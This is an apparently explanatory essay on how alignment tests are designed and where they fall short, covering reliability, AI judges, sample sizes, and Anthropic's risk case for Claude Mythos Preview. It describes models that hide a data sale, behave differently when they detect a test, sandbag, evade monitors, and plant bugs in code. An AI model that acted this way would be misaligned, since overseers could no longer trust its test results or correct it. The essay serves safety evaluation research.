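A tester could measure disclosure in a simulated clinic where the most profitable plan is plan S, which pays for the software by secretly selling patient data. One copy of the system trains on the results of its plans, and another trains under Gregory's scheme. Based on the earlier figures, the first copy should learn to disguise the sale and the second to describe it. If the copies disclose the sale equally often, the result counts against the claim that the scheme makes systems more open. The tester can run this test without deciding whether profit is a good measure of utility.

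A system may leave out plan S because it never found the plan. In a small simulation, the tester can list every plan and its score. The copy that trains on results also provides a check, because if it carries out the sale in disguise, it must have found the plan.

The same method can test for the failures that Gregory concedes. The simulation could include a plan that scores poorly but gives the system more computing power for later questions. If the system submits that plan in disguise, it is giving up reward now to gain more later, as Gregory feared.

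With money as the stand-in, a test can show only that the surviving plans are profitable, not that they are good. Without a stand-in, the tester has to rely on clear cases. If the checker removes the step that copies the records and approves an installer that always erases them, the scheme has failed on every sharpening. But if it approves plan B and rejects plan C, nobody can tell whether it has done well.

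A result with a stand-in may also fail to carry over to the real thing. The rule about sharpenings doesn't cover this case, because profit isn't an admissible definition of what is good for a clinic. There is also a specific reason to expect trouble here, which is that the stand-in ignores privacy. Plan S scores 90 whether or not the system mentions the sale, so the system has no incentive to hide it. But a person who cares about privacy and scores the plans by reading them might give plan S a 20 if it mentions the sale and a 90 if it doesn't. The system would then score higher by hiding the sale, unless the penalty for an incomplete plan is over 70 points and the reader notices that something is missing. The first test could succeed without detecting this problem.

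The tester can address this by varying the stand-in in the ways most likely to affect the result. They could repeat the experiment with a utility that counts privacy, with a reader instead of a program as scorer, and with more capable systems that are better at disguise. If openness persists in all of these versions, the claim is better supported. If it disappears when a reader does the scoring, the tester has found a limit of the scheme without defining "utility".

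### Would a measure of misalignment already be the answer?

Another argument against testing is that a correct measure of misalignment would already contain the answer to what alignment is, so nobody can have the measure before solving the problem. Suppose the clinic could measure how far any plan is from what the manager really wants. A planner could then search for the plan with the smallest distance, and the clinic would need no other account of alignment.

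This is true of a measure that gives the correct number for every plan, but a test needs much less. For example, a program that checks whether the patient records still open after an installation detects one serious failure, even though it contains almost no information about which plan is best. Plans A and B both pass this check when they go well, and so do many useless plans.

People can also judge particular cases without a general rule. The manager can recognise a ruined project on sight and still be unable to write a utility function that identifies every ruined project in advance.

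The argument does give a reason for caution about partial measures, because someone had to supply part of the answer to build each one. Großmann gives the example of researchers removing bias from a program's representation of words. They deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to judge that the first was a harmful stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning. A measure of bias built on different judgements would have given the same program a different score.

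A partial measure is also a proxy, and training on it carries the usual risks. Developers who still want to use the check as evidence should therefore leave it out of the reward.

### Refuting and confirming alignment

The claim that a model is aligned covers everything the model would do in any situation, so a single clear violation refutes it. A thousand good answers don't prove it, because the next one might be a violation.

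*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this asymmetry. The paper counts a system as safe only if it behaves safely on every input, and applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what can be computed about a program's behavior. Suppose the clinic's planner runs some program Q and erases the records when Q finishes. This planner is safe exactly when Q runs forever. A checker that gave the right answer for every possible planner could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which no algorithm can do.

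The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all systems, but a developer may still be able to prove that one particular system is safe, especially if it was designed to be easy to check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system is checkable in principle, though the check may take impossibly long. The paper also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will remain safe after it rewrites its own code. A developer who controls the changes can at least test each new version before releasing it.

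The claim "this model is aligned" meets Popper's standard because it can be refuted, though, like any general law, it cannot be proved. Nobody can check every machine for perpetual motion, yet physicists rely on the conservation of energy because it has survived many serious attempts to refute it. The claim "this model is secretly misaligned" is more like psychoanalysis, since a believer can explain any good behaviour as pretence. To make that claim testable, the believer has to state what would count against it, such as the model behaving no worse when it has no sign that anyone is testing it.

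Refutation is also harder than it looks, because a bad outcome alone doesn't show that a system was misaligned. The system may have caused harm by accident or because someone gave it false information. The violation must also be clear on every sharpening of the vague terms, so a planner's single choice of plan C over plan B is not a refutation.

Evidence can still raise the probability of alignment without proving it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, recommends treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. A test is severe only if an unsafe system would probably fail it. Suppose an aligned planner always passes a type of test and a misaligned one passes half the time. Each pass then doubles the odds that the planner is aligned, and ten independent passes multiply them by 1,024. If a misaligned planner would pass 99% of the time,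 ten passes multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

The worst case is a misaligned system that recognises tests and always passes them, because passing is then no evidence of alignment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if two systems behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, no finite set of behavioural tests can tell them apart. In one illustration, an agent has to cross lava, and all 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails. An agent that always avoids the lava gets perfect marks, but so does one that takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so it doesn't show how likely training is to produce the second kind of agent.

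More useful for a tester is a limit that Santos-Grueiro derives on how far behaviour can change between testing and real use:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest possible difference, between tests and real use, in the probability of any action or set of actions. I is the amount of information, in bits, that the agent's observations give it about whether it is in a test. If I is 0.005, a misaligned agent can be at most 10 percentage points more likely to misbehave in real use than in tests. To lower this limit to 0.3 points, the tester has to reduce I to about 0.0000045. This is extremely demanding, because any difference between test tasks and real ones adds to I.

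A tester can also replace the universal claim with one about frequency. If a planner passes 1,000 independent tests without a violation, its failure rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 0.3%, because a planner with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Evidence can either support or refute this claim. Even a supported claim may not be reassuring, because a system that fails 0.3% of the time will fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Supporting a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million tests without a violation. Großmann therefore argues that rare failures can dominate the risk at scale. Navaie adds that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might encounter, but points out that drug trials have the same limitation and still make claims about treatments more reliable.

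Comparative claims are easier to test. A tester can look for evidence for or against "Planner X loses the records less often than planner Y on these tasks" without knowing what perfect alignment would be. Someone other than the developer can then repeat the comparison, though such independent checks seem to be uncommon. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%.

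## What tests of alignment measure

Once the clinic has decided what counts as a clear failure, it can start testing its planner. The results will be meaningful only if the test is reliable and has construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined the reliability of refusal tests. The researchers gave each request to a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times with different random settings and recorded whether it refused. A single run matched the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of requests. With three runs, agreement rose to 95%.

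A reliable test can still have low construct validity. Suppose the clinic scores plans by how often they mention patient privacy. Everyone who counts gets the same number, so the test is very reliable. But plan S, which pays for the software by selling patient data, could get the top score by discussing privacy on every page, and repeating the test would not reveal the problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

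### Three judges and one set of rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out the rules the company wants its models to follow. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for situations in which such rules conflict or give too little guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Adding versions in which the user leans towards one of the two values brought the total to over 410,000 scenarios.

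Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI gave answers, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The spread of these scores measured how much the twelve models disagreed.

Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then acted as judges. Each read the whole Model Spec, a scenario and an answer from one of five OpenAI models, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if most judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous.

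| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | At least one of the five models failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues take a failure by all five as a sign that the rules are at fault, because if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. For example, some requests could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions", and helping breaks the safety rules.

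Disagreement between models is a good sign that some model will break the rules, but the table doesn't show that it identifies contradictions in particular. Among scenarios where at least one model failed, all five failed about 5% of the time in the random sample and 6% in the sample where the OpenAI models disagreed, a difference well within sampling error.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Over 5,000 answers, the three pairs of judges agreed 68%, 72% and 77% of the time, or 72% on average. Some of that agreement is luck, which Fleiss' kappa corrects for. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

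κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average agreement between pairs of judges, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judges flagged about 40% of answers overall, so two verdicts drawn at random would match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. It would be 1 if the judges always agreed and 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance.

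Kappa can mislead when nearly all verdicts are the same. If one judge passes all 100 plans and another passes 95, they agree on 95%, yet kappa is about 0. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports cases like this. This isn't a problem here because 40% of answers are flagged.

People don't necessarily do better. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models write operational plans, pairs of human experts had an average kappa of 0.43. An AI judge was far more consistent with itself. Rerunning it on the same 190 items changed its kappa with the experts by only 0.004. A clinic that used one AI judge would get repeatable verdicts on questions experts disagree on, and might mistake repeatability for correctness.

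### What the disagreement shows about vague rules

Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules, not to oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge, o3, passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while another, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The Model Spec calls for accuracy but doesn't specify whether a deliberate omission violates it.

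Each judge's reading of the rules is rather like one way of making a vague term precise, and a majority vote hides how much the result depends on which reading is used. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. A tester who wants verdicts that hold on every reading should count only unanimous failures against a model and treat split decisions as a reason to rewrite the rules.

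Some of the disagreement may come from differences in strictness as well as from vagueness, since Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of answers and the other two judges about 36%. More specific questions seem to help. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, three judges classified faults in scientific programs. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 on whether someone had changed a program after its tests without checking it again, but only 0.61 on whether the tests were inadequate.

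Rules can also be too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon, all five OpenAI models refused, and the judges passed every answer even though only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

OpenAI has since tested newer models differently, using 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Each prompt comes with a short note on what compliance means in that case, which settles vague points before anyone sees an answer. The grader, itself a GPT-5 model, scores every answer five times and takes the median to reduce random error.

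Guo and Wolfe say that the Model Spec should in theory be enough by itself, but that the notes made grading more accurate. Their results don't repeat the stress test, because the prompts describe simple, everyday situations. A model could score 100% on them and still face contradictory rules in harder cases. Guo and Wolfe also advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance.

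### What benchmarks leave out

A model that followed every rule could still be part of a system that serves people badly. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical systems built on the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. This difference matters to patients, but no test of the model alone can distinguish the two systems.

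One audit examined what 11 well-known benchmarks, and later five more, score. Two trained coders rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on its coverage of eight aspects of how a system works with its users. None of the 16 scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by citing evidence or admitting uncertainty. Only one gave partial credit for letting the user steer how the model reaches its answer, and the rest gave none. If the clinic chose a planner by such benchmarks, the planner would get no credit for warning the manager that plan C's 1% risk is a guess.

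The coders applied the scheme consistently, with a kappa of 0.87, but their agreement doesn't show that the scheme covers the right things. Vishwarupe and colleagues took the eight aspects largely from research on how people use computers, and they accept that a scheme based on machine-learning research would produce a different audit. Their result establishes a gap in what these benchmarks score, but how much it matters depends on whether users need to check the answers, as the clinic's manager does.

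To test whether the missing measurements would make a difference, they collected 180 transcripts from three models, each under four sets of instructions. One set made the model a plain chatbot, and another explicitly asked it to help users check its answers. That request raised Claude Opus 4.7's average checkability score from 0.42 to 2, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot.

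Each combination had only 15 transcripts, and the contrast may partly reflect progress in following instructions, since GPT-4o is a much older model than Claude Opus 4.7. Even so, a score applies to a model together with its instructions, so a clinic that changes the instructions should test the planner again.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

A test can measure the right thing and still be too small. If a planner fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

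n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs 299 trials without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

Telling one low failure rate from another takes many more trials. Kaur compares how probable the same result is under each rate. Seeing no failures in 300 trials is only about 4.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Seeing just one failure in 520 trials is still evidence for the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five on average.

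Suppose a tester wants to flag a planner at most 5% of the time if its true failure rate is 0.5%, and at least 80% of the time if it is 1%. By the standard formula, this takes about 1,600 trials, with eight failures expected at the lower rate and 16 at the higher. Comparing two planners whose failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, with neither known in advance, takes about 4,700 trials of each.

The case for plan C depends on this range. If losing the patient records is worth −1000, plan C beats plan B only when the risk is below 0.56%, and establishing that with 95% confidence would take 533 clean installations. If the loss is worth −400, plan C beats plan B at any risk below 1.28%, and 234 clean installations are enough. The manager's uncertainty about the value of the loss therefore makes the required size of the test uncertain too.

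In the earlier example with a prior, 79 clean installations were enough to change the choice because the planner's initial risk estimate was already about 1%, and only its average estimate had to fall below 0.56%. Demanding 95% confidence is more cautious, but it can reject a good plan. If plan C's true risk were 0.5%, it would be slightly better than plan B, yet it would have only a 7% chance of getting through 533 installations without a disaster. Rejecting it would lose little, because the two plans differ by only 0.65 points. The amount of testing required becomes a serious problem when the disaster is much worse. If the disaster were worth −1,000,000, plan C would need about 500,000 clean trials.

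These trials must also be independent. Rehearsing plan C 533 times on a copy of the same records would mostly repeat one trial, since a fault that depends on the clinic's database will appear nearly every time or not at all. The clinic would need results from hundreds of different clinics.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the number of test runs needed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on inputs where failures are most likely, and could distinguish error rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on simple maths problems. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies models that typically show no failures in 2,000 runs, where comparing failure rates before and after extra training would take a few hundred thousand runs. The researchers applied the training's effect on the model's outputs in reverse, which made failures common enough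 to measure. They then extrapolated to the rare failure rates, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on that extrapolation.

A skilled attacker may provide more evidence than any of these. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, that is as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 clean prompts are that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind a model is, however often it succeeds.

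### Different aims, same behaviour

More trials don't help if the planner behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Suppose one planner's utility function rewards protecting a clinic's patient records, while another's rewards only staying in use, and the second planner has learned that the clinic replaces any planner that loses records in a test. Both protect the records in every test, but only the first protects them when a loss would go unnoticed for a year.

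Santos-Grueiro's theorem, that no finite set of behavioural tests can separate two such systems, rests on three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in a limited set of situations.
- Systems can respond to clues that they are in a test.
- Two systems with different aims exist that behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's responses. If two systems give every response with the same probability, every possible record is equally likely from either, and no analysis of the records can tell them apart. The proof assumes that such a pair exists. Clues that a situation is a test make this more plausible, because without them it is hard for a system to behave differently in real situations that closely resemble tests.

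To show that such systems are possible, Santos-Grueiro used only ordinary fine-tuning to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a request came with explicit signs of a test and to behave differently when the same request came without them. Because this training was deliberate, the result doesn't show that the behaviour arises by accident.

Different behaviour outside the tests doesn't always mean different aims, either. In the earlier lava example, the agent that takes the shortcut is trying to save steps. Another agent might be trying to avoid the lava but have learned to steer by the guardrails, so it would pass every test and still fall in where there are none. More varied training might fix that agent, whereas the one that saves steps might only learn to recognise more kinds of test.

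Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that testing is useless. Tests find real failures and show how a system behaves in the situations they cover. To learn more than that, a tester needs another kind of evidence, such as what happens inside the model.

### How a laboratory argues that its tests would have worked

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) tries to answer this problem for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily for its own work and released to a few customers in April. The case depends on a distinction between coherent misalignment, where the same bad aims influence most of what a model does, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular situations. For coherent misalignment the argument runs roughly as follows:

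1. A coherently misaligned model has countless opportunities to give itself away.
2. To stay hidden, it must keep secrets, plan without writing its plans down, and choose the right moments to act.
3. Mythos Preview can't do these things reliably.
4. Anthropic saw no sign of such aims in its audits, its training records or its monitoring of real use.
5. The model therefore probably doesn't have them.

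The evidence for the third step comes from tests of stealth. In one, the model had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. It also failed to protect a secret password over long conversations, as all recent Claude models do.

A model could fail such tests on purpose to seem harmless. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, partly because the side-task scores fit the trend across earlier models, but can't rule it out. In one transcript from a different test, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious. Anthropic also found that a technical error had exposed the model's written reasoning to the reward system in 8% of training episodes, which could have taught the model to make that reasoning look better.

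To address the worry that the model behaves well only in tests, Anthropic monitored real work inside the company, which is not a test. It also suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test and ran its audits again. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly going along with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Suppressing this activity provides the kind of evidence from inside a model that Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not rule out, although Anthropic has no direct proof that the method would expose a model that was hiding something.

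The most informative check was to audit models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic has run four such exercises, and its audit missed the problem in the latest one. The model in that exercise put bugs into code, but only after several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic says that its monitoring detects the bugs, and that its staff don't currently use models in a way that would trigger this behavior.

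If a misaligned model had a one-in-four chance of passing the audit, a clean result would multiply the odds that a model is aligned by four, which is useful but far from decisive. Four exercises are also too few to estimate that chance, because one miss in four is compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 81%, and the exercises differed in difficulty.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the evidence in *Claude Mythos*, accepts Anthropic's conclusion about this model. But he argues that fairly simple strategies would let a misaligned model pass all the tests, if it could arrive at them unnoticed during training, and that the missed model confirms this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, yet the most worrying behaviour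 appeared only afterwards, in monitored work. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release and continuous monitoring.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for its previous models. Its argument is strongest against the possibility that the model is misaligned nearly all the time. Anthropic says that audits provide less evidence about narrow failures. The rare disaster that the clinic worries about with plan C would be a narrow failure, because it would happen only under particular conditions.

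### Whose values should shape the measure?

Someone also has to decide what a test of alignment should measure. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, how closely, and what is given up to achieve it. On this view, the people a system affects should be able to challenge how its developers evaluate it. Philosophers have tried something similar with measures of well-being. For instance, Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian worked with a British charity whose staff and beneficiaries helped define well-being and choose the survey questions.

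In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) objects that a measure built this way may never become a proper quantity. On a proper scale, equal differences mean the same thing at every point. For example, a rise from 10 to 15 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 25, whichever thermometer is used.

Ohnesorge's example is earthquake size. The first widely used scales ranked intensity by effects that people cared about and could report. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, identified by signs ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic". Maps made from residents' reports showed where it was dangerous to build. But the step from level 3 to level 5 was not necessarily equal to the step from 5 to 7, and different signs could indicate different levels for the same earthquake in the same place.

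In 1935 Charles Richter introduced magnitude, which gives each earthquake one number:

M = log₁₀(A / A₀(d))

A is the largest movement that a seismograph records at distance d, and A₀(d) is the movement that a standard shock would produce there. A later scale by Keiiti Aki measures the slip at the source by multiplying the area of the fault that moved, the distance it moved, and the stiffness of the rock. Measurements of this quantity agree across regions and instruments. To reach this agreement, seismologists had to change the meaning of "size" from the damage in a town to an event deep underground, setting aside what residents wanted to know.

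Ohnesorge argues that if quantifying a concept usually means redefining it, and the new definition often no longer serves the people who cared about the old one, then scientists must often choose between a proper quantity and a measure that reflects those people's values. Ohnesorge adds that no one has yet produced a measure that achieves both.

The clinic's utilities come from the manager's own preferences, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives meaning to the differences between them. But they haven't met Ohnesorge's other requirement, that different instruments agree, because the method of asking about gambles affects the answers. Ohnesorge's case suggests that consulting more people may not be enough to make "alignment" measurable in the way temperature is.

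The history also supports the opposite view. Magnitude was of little use for working out which towns were at risk, and seismologists in this century have revived intensity scales based on residents' reports for this. Those scales suited the residents' purpose better, even though they were not proper quantities. One case can't show how often the two goals conflict. Earthquakes also have a physical source that seismologists could measure instead, while it is unclear what the equivalent would be for alignment.

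A clinic that compares planners could count the records lost per thousand installations. The figure would mean the same at any clinic, but a missing vaccination date and a missing drug allergy would count equally. Patients might prefer a scale that sorts losses into minor, serious and life-threatening. A planner could not multiply those categories by probabilities, but patients would learn more from them about whether to trust it with their records.
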